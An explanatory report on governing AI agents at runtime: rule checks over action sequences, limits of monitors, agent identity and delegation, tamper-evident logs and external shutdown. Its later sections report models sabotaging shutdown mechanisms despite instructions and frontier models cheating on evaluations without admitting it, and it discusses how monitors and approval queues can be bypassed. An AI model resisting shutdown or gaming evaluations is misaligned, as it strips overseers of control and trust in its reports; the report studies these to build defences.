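*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* treats a policy as a function with four inputs: the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the action it proposes, and facts that the organisation keeps about all its agents. Ordinary access control uses only the identity and the type of action, so it can forbid all emails or none. The facts about all agents cover cases that no single agent's history would reveal, such as when one agent reads the quotation and another sends the email.

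The software can usually check each step against the whole history without storing all of it. It can instead keep a few values and update them as the agent works, such as the running total U, whether a person has approved the order, how confidential the most sensitive document was, and how many steps the agent has taken.

Kurady and colleagues describe another failure that depends on sequence, this time in insurance. An insurer refers any account with past losses above $250,000 to a manager. A first document shows $210,000, so the account passes, but a later document adds $75,000 and nobody checks the new total. The purchasing agent could make the same mistake with an order for €4,800 that picks up a €400 delivery charge after the check. The remedy is to repeat the check on the final amount. The same applies to approvals. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes that an approval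 should lapse if the inputs or the rules change before the agent acts, so a person who approved an order at €5,200 would have to approve it again if it rose to €7,000.

In the other case, a policy requires accounts with three or more material exceptions to go to a more senior person. The system finds four in one account. One component resolves an address mismatch, another removes a duplicate claim, and a third dismisses a discrepancy as too small to matter. Each acts within its authority, but the final check counts only one exception and doesn't escalate the account. To fix this, the software has to recount the exceptions from the original evidence, which is impossible if earlier components deleted what they dismissed.

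According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), most defences that come with today's agents mainly apply rules to single tool calls or prompts. The study examines temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, as a way to write rules that cover several steps. It also notes that such rules are weak where they depend on parts of the record that an attacker can write to. If the firm totals spending by project, and the agent copies the project code from a supplier's email, the supplier can influence which total an order counts towards.

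### What a monitor cannot enforce

Software cannot enforce some rules even with a complete and accurate record. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which policies a monitor (software that watches another program) can enforce if it sees only the steps the program has taken so far and can stop it before the next one. Any policy that such a monitor can enforce has to meet three conditions.

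1. Each run of the program complies or fails by itself, without comparison to other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can put it right.
3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call policies like these safety properties, meaning that each states that some particular bad thing never happens. The €5,000 rule is a safety property, with or without the running total. An order sent without approval breaks the rule immediately, and later approval doesn't change that. The rule about quotations and emails is also a safety property. One of Schneider's examples has the same form. It forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file, and the monitor needs only two states to enforce it, "has not read a file" and "has read a file".

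A monitor cannot enforce a promise that something will eventually happen. If a firm's policy is that every losing bidder eventually receives an explanation, the agent could always send one later, so the monitor can never conclude that the agent has broken the policy. Schneider gives the example of a customer who pays for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else until it has served the customer, but it cannot make the seller provide the service, because the seller can stop acting altogether.

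Adding a ten-day deadline turns the promise into a safety property, because a violation is visible on day eleven. The monitor still cannot prevent the violation, because the deadline still passes if the agent is halted. Schneider uses a maximum waiting time to show that not every safety property is enforceable. In practice, the firm would have software alert a person on day eight, and meeting the deadline would then depend on that person.

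The first condition matters most for fair ranking. One reasonable meaning of "fair" is that a supplier's position should not depend on its owner's nationality. Testing this requires knowing how the agent would have ranked the same bid from a different owner, but the monitor has access only to the ranking the agent produced. Schneider makes the same argument about information-flow policies, which govern what people can infer from watching a system. Whether one value reveals another depends on what would have happened in other runs.

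A firm can often enforce a stricter rule instead. It could strip names and addresses from the bids before the model sees them, so that nationality is much less likely to influence the result. But then the model can't take delivery distance into account, which may be a good reason to prefer a supplier. Schneider warns that a stricter policy may forbid runs that the original policy allowed. In the extreme case, a monitor that blocks everything enforces every safety property. The running total has the same drawback, since it holds up unrelated small orders that didn't need review.

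*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends Schneider's result to agents that use tools, where many actions cannot be undone. Software can enforce a daily cap on payments to each recipient, or a rule that the agent sends nothing after the user revokes its access. But a gate that must allow or block a payment at once cannot enforce the rule "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." Software that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce it, much as an escrow service does.

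Fuzzy rules, such as a ban on emailing personal data, need a judge, usually another model, and it will make mistakes. Ray ran an agent through 949 test episodes with and without a gate controlled by a small language model. The gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. Both models were tiny by current standards, and a stronger judge would probably do better, but it would still involve a trade-off between missed violations and blocked work, unlike checking an amount against a €5,000 limit.

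Firms with several rules also have to decide how the rules combine. Schneider notes that when separate monitors each enforce one policy, the program has to satisfy all of them. In *AESP*, by contrast, an agent with several policies may pay if any one of them permits it, because each policy counts as a grant of permission. If a firm wrote "may pay approved suppliers" and "may pay up to €5,000" as two such policies, a €400 order from an unapproved supplier would go through. Weighted scores can be just as permissive. Zabolotnii tested a rule that added up risk signals and blocked an action when the total was too high. With the example weights, it allowed 56 of 63 constructed cases that it should have blocked. After tuning with hindsight, it matched a rule under which every check had to pass, but a firm has to choose its weights without hindsight.

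### Where the check sits

Koch attaches runtime checks to the tool-dispatch boundary, the point where the harness has received a tool call but not yet carried it out. According to Schneider's analysis, the monitor at any such point must also observe every relevant step, and the program must not be able to tamper with the monitor.

The first requirement is broader than it looks. A rule against sending messages covers every message only if the engineers have identified every way of sending one, and Schneider notes that some of these may lie deep within the system. A control can check only the actions that pass through it, and *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) counts 15 kinds of path by which an agent's decision can take effect.

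How precisely software can state a rule also depends on the agent's tools. *Tether* (2026) compares two settings for a rule that forbids uploading a copy of a certain file. Software can state the rule exactly if the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, but can only approximate it if the agent has a general command line, where each action is a string of text. Similarly, if the purchasing agent's ordering tool has separate fields for supplier and price, "above €5,000" is a simple comparison. If the agent orders through a web browser, the harness receives clicks and has to work out which of them commits the firm to pay.

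The harness should also take the price from the order, not from the model's description of it. *TrustBound* authorises a payment using only facts extracted from the seller's authenticated checkout. If someone presents a signed checkout for $200 with a separate claim that the price is $1, the system rejects the payment.

### Catalogues and formal rules

The AI Life Cycle Core Principles framework takes a different approach and is essentially a catalogue. It has 37 principles and, according to Stanford Law School's *From Principles to Practice*, 48 controls, each classified by domain, function and the principles it serves. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* matches these controls to common proposals for overseeing agents. Kill switches come under the Human-Centered and Safety principles, human approval gates under those two and Fundamental Rights, and logging under Accountability,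 Safety and Security.

A firm can use a catalogue like this to find controls it has forgotten. Koch's method cannot do this because it works on one requirement at a time. But the firm still has to supply the condition, the threshold and the owner. The mapping also provides no test of whether a control satisfies the principle listed beside it. Logging alone, for example, does not satisfy Accountability.

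Robotics researchers have put more effort into the wording of the rules. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out a process for deriving rules from social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Each rule gives an action the agent should take when something happens, with exceptions introduced by "unless". *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) extends this process to five stages. Developers list what the agent can do, and work out rules with ethicists, lawyers and users. They then check the rules against each other, build them into the agent, and verify that it complies. If they can't find a workable combination of rules and capabilities, they should stop the project.

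Their example is a care robot that calls emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, unless the person does not assent. Assent is a measurable proxy for the principle of autonomy. It is sensible but imperfect, because a person who is confused after a fall may refuse help they would normally want.

The purchasing firm could use the "unless" clause to write a rule such as "When an order exceeds €5,000, wait for approval, unless it replaces failed safety equipment, in which case place the order and notify the head of procurement." Koch's tuple could hold this exception in its condition, but it doesn't specify which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

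Calinescu and colleagues use software to find such disagreements. The care robot also has a rule to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the alarm sounds shortly after someone on the floor has declined help, one rule requires the call and the other forbids it. Their tools can also detect when a set of rules is too restrictive, meaning it prevents something the agent exists to do, or insufficient, meaning it permits something the developers have listed as unacceptable. In principle, a check for insufficiency could have exposed the gap in the €5,000 rule before the agent placed any orders, but only if someone had already listed "the firm commits €6,000 in a week without approval" as an unacceptable outcome.

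Enforcing rules like these is fast enough for practical use. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, ran nine rules for a care robot through 750 tests and measured an average delay of about 76 milliseconds. They acknowledge that the nine rules may not cover every ethically relevant situation. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree, so a rule need not be either satisfied or broken. That may suit a word like "fair" better than a yes-or-no condition, although somebody still has to choose the degree of unfairness at which the agent must stop.

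None of these methods removes the need for judgment. Townsend and colleagues write that applying a principle "is never mechanical, always involves judgement". A formal check can show that a set of rules is consistent, but it cannot reveal a concern that nobody raised. Zabolotnii had a model from a different company write 124 new test cases without seeing the rules. The strict version of the decision rule, which required every check to pass, still let through 35 of the 79 faults in them because no check looked for those faults.

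For the purchasing agent, forced labour at a supplier's factory could be a fault of this kind. If none of the tuples covers it, a €400 order for chairs from that factory passes every check. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* recommends reviewing what developers included, changed or left out as they turned ethical judgments into a design. For the engineering firm, that means listing the requirements that never became rules and naming someone who must review the list.

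## Naming who answers: owners, agent identity and records

Koch's method ends by naming an accountable owner for every control. For the €5,000 rule, the owner was the head of procurement. Recording her job title is easier than making sure that someone investigating a bad order can trace it to a person who can answer for it.

An agent often needs more than one owner. The head of procurement can explain the agent's choice of supplier, but if the agent also updates suppliers' bank details, the finance team knows far more about the risks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a practitioner's review of how to run programming agents, describes a configuration with seven rows, one for each class of action. Each row lists an owner and whether software blocks the action or a person must review it and decide. The purchasing firm could keep a similar list, with separate rows for placing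 orders and changing bank details.

### Borrowed logins

The quickest way to connect an agent to a firm's systems is to give it an existing login. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a procurement assistant launched on a tight deadline. The team reuses a service account (a login meant for software) that has broad purchasing rights. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that exceeded delegated authority, contracts awarded without competition and altered bank details. The agent has no named sponsor, and the evidence is scattered across chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs.

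Using an employee's login is worse in one respect, because the logs then name the wrong actor. If an office manager asks for monitors and the agent orders them under her login, the supplier and the accounting system both record that she placed the order. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, point out that no later log can distinguish the agent's actions from hers. An employee who placed a bad order herself could also blame the agent. These records lack what security engineers call non-repudiation, meaning that people cannot credibly deny what they did.

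NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns that people now commonly share their own credentials with agents. Many also run agents on their own computers, where the agents have all of the user's access rights. Fixed access keys are also risky because anyone who obtains one can use it, and people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

### An identity of its own

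The alternative has two parts, and the first is an identity that belongs to the agent alone. Oswal and Cadeddu, who work for a company that sells agent controls, build this identity on SPIFFE, a framework for identifying running software. The platform checks facts that the agent's program can't set, such as where it is running, and issues a credential that expires within minutes, so nobody has to give the agent a password.

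The agent also needs a delegation credential, a short-lived signed token that names the agent and the person it acts for, and limits what the agent may do. Firms can build one on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people give one app limited access to their account in another. The accounting system can then record both names, as in "ordering agent, for the office manager".

The receiving system must take both names from the credential. Oswal and Cadeddu note that if the system reads them from the text of the agent's message, the agent can in effect choose its own identity.

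Jarmak describes a simpler arrangement for a service that only reads company data. Every request runs under the identity of the person who made it, and the audit log records that person. The agent can never do more than its user could, which is an advantage over a powerful shared account, but some requests fail because the user lacks a permission that the shared account had. If an agent spends money, the log would also have to name the agent. Otherwise, as with a borrowed login, it would not show who acted.

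Standards bodies have not settled the details. In February 2026 Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, set out NIST's plans for a demonstration project and asked for public comment. Their questions were basic:

- What information does an agent's identity need to include?
- Should the identity be permanent or last for a single task?
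- How should one party delegate authority to another?
- How can a firm tie an agent's action back to a human authorisation?

The paper covers agents inside a company but not agents from untrusted outside sources. This could exclude a supplier's sales agent that negotiates with the engineering firm's own agent.

Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The NIST centre running the project has since published a summary of them, and NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence) lists a draft project description among the remaining steps. The US government's own agencies also have no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, according to Doug Cossa, an official cited in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

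A firm doesn't have to wait for this work to finish, because NIST considers short-lived, tightly limited credentials possible with today's standards. The main obstacle may be effort. Oswal and Cadeddu report that the largest obstacle to adoption of their design has been its need for an extra program running beside every agent.

### What a log entry needs

A good log entry lets a stranger, such as an external auditor, reconstruct the action without asking the people involved. Take the order for 400 monitors instead of 40, and suppose that the request came from the office manager and the price was €160 each. The entry might look like this:

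| Field | Entry | What it lets the auditor find out |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The office manager | Whose request the agent was carrying out |
| Agent | The ordering agent, with a number for this run | Which of several simultaneous runs placed the order |
| Model and instructions | The exact version of each | Whether the same system would do it again |
| Policy | The €5,000 rule, version 3 | Which rule applied that day |
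| Action and arguments | Submit order: 400 monitors, €64,000, supplier's name | What the agent asked the harness to do |
| Decision | Held for approval, then allowed | Whether the check worked |
| Approver | A senior buyer | Who let the order through |
| Time | Of the request, the approval and the order | Whether the approval came first |

Published designs cover different parts of this list. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents that logs the caller, the capability it used, the policy version, the decision, and digests of the input and output. A digest, or hash, is a short code computed from data, and almost any change to the data changes the code. The listed fields don't include an approver or the person the agent is working for. For a system that deploys software, Jarmak suggests recording who approved the action, which identity executed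 it, and who has the authority to reverse it. Recording who can reverse an action is unusual, and it is useful because an investigator then knows whom to call while there is still time to cancel the order.

Storing digests keeps confidential quotations out of the log, but an auditor cannot read a digest. The auditor can only use it to check whether a document produced later is the original, so the firm must keep the documents too. The trade-off is sharper in Oswal and Cadeddu's system when an agent attempts an undefined action. The system refuses the action and stores the names of the arguments without their values, because nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep. An auditor would learn that an agent tried to send a payment with an "amount" field, but not how much it tried to send.

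The policy version is easy to overlook. If the firm changes the €5,000 rule in June to include delivery charges, an order from May can wrongly look like a violation. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore never edit a definition. They add a new version, and each log entry points to the version that applied.

The log should also record proposals that people rejected or changed and those that timed out, as Jarmak recommends, because a log of only completed actions makes an agent look more reliable than it is.

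*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes adding reasoning traces, the text in which the model works towards a decision. These can give an investigator a lead, but they may not contain the model's real reasons.

### Making later changes visible

A log is weak evidence if the people it might embarrass can edit it. Hash-linking makes edits visible. Each entry gets a digest computed from its own contents and from the digest of the entry before it:

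hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

Here rₙ is the nth entry, H is the function that computes digests, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data together.

Suppose the monitor order is entry 57, and someone later changes "400" to "40". The digest of entry 57 no longer matches its contents. If the person recalculates it, entry 58 fails to match, because its digest depended on the old one. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every digest from entry 57 to the end of the log.

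A computer can do that quickly, so the system also signs each entry with a secret key. Anyone can check the signatures, but only the key holder can make new ones. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, the key stays inside a separate key-management service. Customers can export the records and check them with an independent tool.

Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that an operator with access to both the database and the signing service could still rewrite the history and sign it again. Only someone holding an earlier export could prove the change. The engineering firm could therefore send its external auditor a copy of the latest digest every night. An insider would then need the auditor's help to alter an old entry undetected.

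Deletion at the end of the log is harder to detect than deletion elsewhere. If someone removes the last ten entries, the remaining ones still match each other, so an export must also include proof that it is complete. Signing each entry before the agent may act slows the system down, but signing a moment later leaves new entries briefly unprotected.

Someone also has to make sure the checks happen. While building their system, Oswal and Cadeddu had a verifier that showed as ready for fifty days without verifying anything.

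### One order through three agents

The monitor order could easily involve more than one agent. Suppose the office manager sends her request to a planning agent, which asks a sourcing agent to find a supplier. The sourcing agent passes the chosen quotation to an ordering agent, which places the order. When the invoice for 400 monitors arrives, the finance director traces the order back through the agents.

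1. The order number leads to the ordering agent's log entry. Its credential lists the whole chain: the ordering agent, called by the sourcing agent, called by the planning agent, for the office manager.
2. The sourcing agent's entry shows that it received a request for 40 monitors and passed on an order for 400, so this is where the number changed.
3. The planning agent's entry contains the original request and the office manager's name.

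The chain breaks if even one handover omits the person's name. This happens when the ordering agent has its own permanent permission to buy and the sourcing agent just sends it a message saying "order 400 monitors". The log then shows only that the sourcing agent asked for the order. If the sourcing agent was handling a dozen requests at the time, the finance director has to guess from the timestamps which request led to the order.

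Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, asks whether an agent that receives a task should have the authority of the agent that delegated it, its own authority, or neither. If the ordering agent uses its own authority, the office manager can use it to buy things she has no permission to buy. If it inherits all of her authority, it can do far more than order monitors. It is better to narrow the authority at each handover, so that the ordering agent receives permission only to buy 40 monitors, once, for the office manager. That limit would also have stopped the order for 400.

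Several proposed standards attempt this. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, which are meant to carry the terms of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents. Tallam describes a design in which each agent adds a link to a token and cannot remove earlier links. Trial versions rejected all 600 attempted attacks and verified a token in 0.049 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be a barrier. But Tallam concludes that nobody has yet produced a complete architecture. One remaining difficulty is that a person's authority can change while the agents are still working.

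Even an unbroken delegation chain leaves out some of what shaped the order. The sourcing agent may have asked a fourth agent for stock levels and received a wrong figure. That fourth agent isn't in the ordering agent's chain, because it supplied information and delegated nothing. Booth and colleagues list tracking data sources as a separate area of work from delegation, and an investigator would need records of both.

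The chain also ends at the office manager, who asked for 40 monitors and did nothing wrong, because a delegation credential identifies the person whose request started the work. The accountable owner is the head of procurement, whose name appears nowhere in the chain. The firm has to record her ownership separately, with dates, so that an investigator can see who owned the ordering agent on the day of the order.

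### From who acted to who answers

With all of this in place, the finance director has the names of an office manager, a senior buyer, a head of procurement and three agents. Some frameworks go little further than this. Cheng and colleagues define accountability as keeping an agent's decisions "attributable and explainable", and expect the records to help organisations assign responsibility. The records help, but the director still can't tell from them which of the three people to question, and the log doesn't oblige any of them to reply.

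Jarmak distinguishes provenance, which concerns who or what contributed to a piece of work, from being answerable for the decision to use it. When Jarmak, who maintains a software project, takes over a change that someone else wrote, the original author keeps the credit and Jarmak becomes answerable for including it. The record shows both facts, but Jarmak is answerable because of the decision to put the change forward, not because the record preserves it. Similarly, the head of procurement answers for the monitors because she accepted the role and the finance director is entitled to question her.

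Jarmak suggests testing this by having the firm ask users, operators, reviewers and owners who can explain a given action, who could have stopped it and who could reverse it. The approach comes from a study of 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems, which found gaps between what users expected the car to do and what it did. If the finance director names the head of procurement and she names the IT department, nobody is answering for the action, even though the firm has a complete log.

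There is little evidence on whether naming an owner makes agents safer or better run. Jarmak's chapter on accountability offers only seven pieces of evidence for the four practices it recommends. Jarmak rates two of the seven as strong, and neither concerns owners. One found that developers' limited understanding of an agent held them back from using more automation. In the other, a laboratory study of 28 developers, those told that code was machine-generated checked it more and repaired it better, though with more mental effort. This is some reason to think that attribution changes how people review work, at least for short pieces of code. Jarmak describes the rest of the literature as mostly surveys, frameworks and position papers, with little measurement of systems in real use.

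### Owners who have left or cannot act

If the head of procurement resigns, the firm will normally disable her login. An agent that uses her login will then stop working, unless someone keeps the account open so that orders can continue. But an agent with its own identity will keep running, and its owner will be someone who no longer works there. Oswal and Cadeddu observe that corporate identity systems track people as they join, change roles and leave, and that agents have no such life cycle.

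The firm can have the harness refuse orders unless the agent's owner is a current employee. This check is worth having, but any current employee's name will satisfy it. If the owner leaves and the personnel system automatically substitutes her manager, the agent keeps running, and the manager may never have heard of it. It is better to pause the agent until a successor agrees to take it on, although a busy successor can agree without finding out what the agent does.

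Anyone with access to a model can create an agent, so some agents never had an owner. To find them, Oswal and Cadeddu propose comparing the agents that appear in the firm's code with those that are running and those that hold credentials. An agent that holds a credential but appears in no code deserves urgent attention. They have a scanner, but it isn't yet part of their running system.

An owner who is still at the firm may lack the power to change what the agent does. For example, the head of procurement may want the ordering agent to reject quantities above 100, but only the IT department can edit its settings. Jarmak recommends checking whether owners can authorise, alter, stop or reverse an action using their own logins, because a demonstration by an administrator doesn't show what the owners can do. If they can't, the firm should give them the power or make someone who has it the owner.

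### Approvals that nobody gave

Jarmak built a queue to hold certain decisions until a person approved them. An audit found ways around it. Some scripts carried on when a required component was missing, and some commands ran without the validation the queue was supposed to enforce. The system could report that an approval existed even when the action had bypassed the person.

The purchasing firm could make the same mistake. Suppose the harness writes "approved by the senior buyer" whenever an order leaves the queue, and a fault releases the order for 400 monitors while the approval service is down. The log now contains a false entry with a valid signature and a correct place in the chain, and hash-linking protects it from tampering just as it protects the true entries. The senior buyer then has to explain a decision she never made, with the log as the strongest evidence against her.

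The remedy is to make the entry depend on something only the buyer can produce. If she signs the order's details with her own key, which neither the harness nor the agent can use, an order released by a fault will have no signature. This fails if the agent has her credentials, and NIST warns that agents can request them through features designed for asking people questions.

With these precautions, attribution translates cleanly into technical controls. If every agent has its own identity, every handover carries the person's name, and every approval comes from the approver's own key, an auditor who follows the record will know who acted. Answerability still translates poorly, because the firm could satisfy all these controls while the head of procurement never opens the log and the finance director never asks her about it.

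## Shutdown mechanisms held outside the agent

A good record lets the finance director trace the order for 400 monitors after it has gone wrong. To catch a bad order in time, somebody at the firm has to be able to stop the agent while it is working. An external shutdown mechanism is a means of stopping an agent that meets three conditions:

1. The agent cannot alter the mechanism.
2. The mechanism works without the agent's cooperation.
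3. An identified person may use it.

A stop button can easily end up under the agent's control or without an identified user. Suppose the harness checks a settings file before each tool call and refuses the call if the file contains the word "stopped". If the agent can edit that file, it can switch itself back on, perhaps by accident while tidying a folder. A button in a chat window that only sends the model the message "stop" works only if the model complies. A switch that a dozen administrators may use has no identified user unless one of them is responsible for using it.

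*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technology, describes what can happen when anyone may press a stop button but no one is required to. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

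Letting anyone press the stop button still makes sense when anyone can see the hazard. Perez wants agents that control physical equipment, such as ovens, to have a manual stop that needs no password. But open access doesn't make anyone answerable for failing to act. Even if everyone in the office may stop the purchasing agent, the firm needs one person who is responsible for stopping it.

The mechanism also has to check who is using it. In one case Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had copied its owner's display name. This worked because the stop command was an ordinary message and the agent itself judged who had sent it.

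### Whether models accept being stopped

The best-known evidence that a model may not cooperate with a shutdown comes from Palisade Research, a non-profit. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave thirteen models simple problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, each model learned that the computer was about to shut down, which would leave the task incomplete. The researchers recorded whether the model allowed the shutdown or sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on.

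More than 100,000 trials were run on models current in 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Perez reports that some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown.

Both the wording of the instruction to allow shutdown and its placement strongly affected how often models resisted. Developers usually put their most important rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions that take priority over anything the user types. Yet most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. A developer who moved the instruction there to strengthen it would probably have made resistance more likely.

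In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind had already offered a less alarming explanation of Palisade's early results. They argued that the instructions were ambiguous because the model had to both finish a task and allow a shutdown, and the instructions didn't specify which took priority. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting.

This is good evidence that the model was not trying to preserve itself. It is less reassuring for anyone who has to control an agent, because people often write ambiguous instructions. An office manager who asks for monitors "by Friday, whatever it takes" unintentionally creates much the same conflict.

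The 97% figure is not a forecast. Perez points out that such experiments use stylised dilemmas, that models often suspect they are being tested, and that no rates exist for ordinary use. Chen and colleagues found much less of the behaviour in a 2026 benchmark that used realistic, harmless scenarios. The rate of misbehaviour connected with resisting shutdown was 15.8%, compared with 26.0% for misbehaviour connected with saving effort.

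These rates also come from older models, so they may be too high or too low for the agents firms use now. The more recent evidence is indirect. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that every frontier model it tested had attempted to cheat in evaluations, and that none reliably admitted it. Cheating on a test is different from resisting a shutdown, but the finding gives firms little reason to assume that newer models follow instructions.

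There is a theoretical reason for caution too. An agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running. A designer might try to cancel this incentive by penalising disobedience, but if disobeying a stop command costs the agent P and finishing the task is worth V, the agent still gains by disobeying whenever

V > P

No finite penalty for ignoring a stop command is large enough for every possible task. Benavoli and colleagues, whose proof Perez summarises, conclude that obeying the command must take priority over every other objective, so that the agent never weighs it against the value of the task.

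*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) describes Microsoft's plan to train a similar order of priorities into its models. The draft code, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model that follows the code must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. In Palisade's experiment, such a model would leave the problem unsolved.

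Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there is no evidence on how well it works. Even if it works well, it will have the limits of an instruction. Training is still worthwhile because engineers can overlook a way around an external mechanism, and a model that accepts shutdown is less likely to look for one.

An external mechanism can stop an agent even when the model refuses to stop, because the refusal has no effect unless the harness carries out the tool calls that follow. Perez notes that ordinary measures such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop the harness whatever the model writes.

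### Six places to stop an agent

An agent depends on several pieces of equipment, often belonging to different companies. Perez identifies six places where someone could stop it.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What a stop there fails to reach |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model's provider | Tool calls that the model has already written |
| The connections to tools | The firm that uses the agent | The agent itself, which may try again or find another tool |
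| The server that runs the harness | The firm or its cloud provider | The model, and any new copy of the harness that starts elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | The model's provider | The harness, which still has tool calls in progress |
| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Chips already in use, because export controls restrict buying chips and not running them |
| The power supply | The electricity company or data centre | Everything the agent has already done elsewhere (and the power cut may damage the logs) |

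The engineering firm directly controls only the connections to tools and, perhaps, the server that runs the harness. If the firm disconnects only the ordering tool, the agent may email the supplier instead. A switch that makes the harness refuse every tool call is better, but only if every call passes through that harness.

The model's provider can stop far more, usually more than the firm wants. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July. A purchasing agent running on Fable 5 would have stopped mid-task without anyone at the firm deciding to stop it.

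A provider's switch easily meets the first two conditions, but the person authorized to use it works for another company, so the head of procurement cannot expect the provider to halt one order because she telephoned. According to Perez, no law requires the firms that share a deployment to cooperate in stopping it. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on technical access and assistance, but only for complying with the Act. It does not specify what they owe each other in an emergency.

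Voluntary cooperation can fail when an agent most needs to be stopped. When the Conficker computer worm spread from late 2008, antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Perez therefore proposes a binding plan, agreed before the agent starts work, among everyone whose help would be needed to stop it. For the engineering firm, this could be a clause in its cloud contract that gives a telephone number, a response time and the name of the person entitled to call.

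Some researchers propose reversing the default, with processors that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews their authorisation. Short-lived credentials already work somewhat like this. If the ordering agent's credential expires every ten minutes, the firm can stop new orders by not renewing it, even after losing contact with the agent. But a fault in the renewal service would stop every agent at once. And if software renews the credential automatically, nobody is deciding whether the agent should continue.

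### Revoking authority down a chain of agents

Stopping one agent doesn't necessarily stop the agents it has delegated work to. Suppose the request for monitors has again passed from the planning agent to the sourcing agent and then to the ordering agent. At 10:00 the head of procurement stops the planning agent, and her screen soon shows three reassuring messages. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why none of these messages proves that the delegated work has stopped.

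- "Cancellation acknowledged." In the main protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, cancelling a task is a request. The acknowledgement shows that the other side received it or tried to comply, and the work may still be going on.
- "Credential revoked." The planning agent can no longer use its credential, but the ordering agent may hold a separate one derived from it. A system that accepted a job earlier may also finish it without checking the credential again.
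- "Program closed." The planning agent is no longer running on this machine. The tasks, timers and messages it created may be on others.

The ordering system can therefore still order the monitors at 10:05. If the sourcing agent queued the order at 9:58, the queue accepted it while the authority behind it was valid. The ordering system will process the order as usual unless it checks that authority again first.

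Shutting down every agent below the planning agent can stop unrelated work that is still authorized. The sourcing agent may also be buying helmets for a building site, with the site manager's permission, which has nothing to do with the monitors. But leaving the sourcing agent running is risky, because it could go on using the cancelled authority alongside the valid one.

Zhu and Wang propose a procedure that withdraws one source of authority and leaves the others in place. The procedure has four steps when applied to the monitors.

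1. The firm marks the authority for the monitor request as cancelled, so that no system can issue new tasks or credentials under it.
2. Each system that can produce a real effect, such as the order queue or the payment service, puts up a "fence". From then on it refuses any action that relies on the cancelled authority.
3. Each system reports what it had accepted before its fence went up, what is still open, and what it passed on to other systems.
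4. A program combines the reports and checks that every message one system sent matches one that another system received and accounted for.

The sourcing agent may carry on buying helmets, but only after it switches explicitly to the site manager's permission.

The matching in the last step is needed because separate reports can all be true and still miss an order. The order queue might report that it has nothing waiting to go out, a moment before the sourcing agent's message makes it send an order. The payment service might report that it has received nothing, a moment before that order arrives and the payment goes through.

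The procedure ends in one of three verdicts: the authority has no remaining effect, it still has some effect, or its effect is unknown. If a system does not respond in time, the verdict is always "unknown". This is a good rule for the head of procurement's screen, because an unresponsive system may be idle or may be about to spend €64,000.

In Zhu and Wang's tests, a scheduled action went through in two runs that relied on cancellation alone and in one that cancelled the authority at its source but put up no fence. Two runs that cancelled the authority at its source and also put up a fence blocked the action. The suite has only 17 tests and involves no real service providers, so it supports the logic of the design more than its practicality. An outside supplier's system may offer no way to check what it has accepted or to make it reject requests, in which case the firm can never confirm that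 the shutdown worked.

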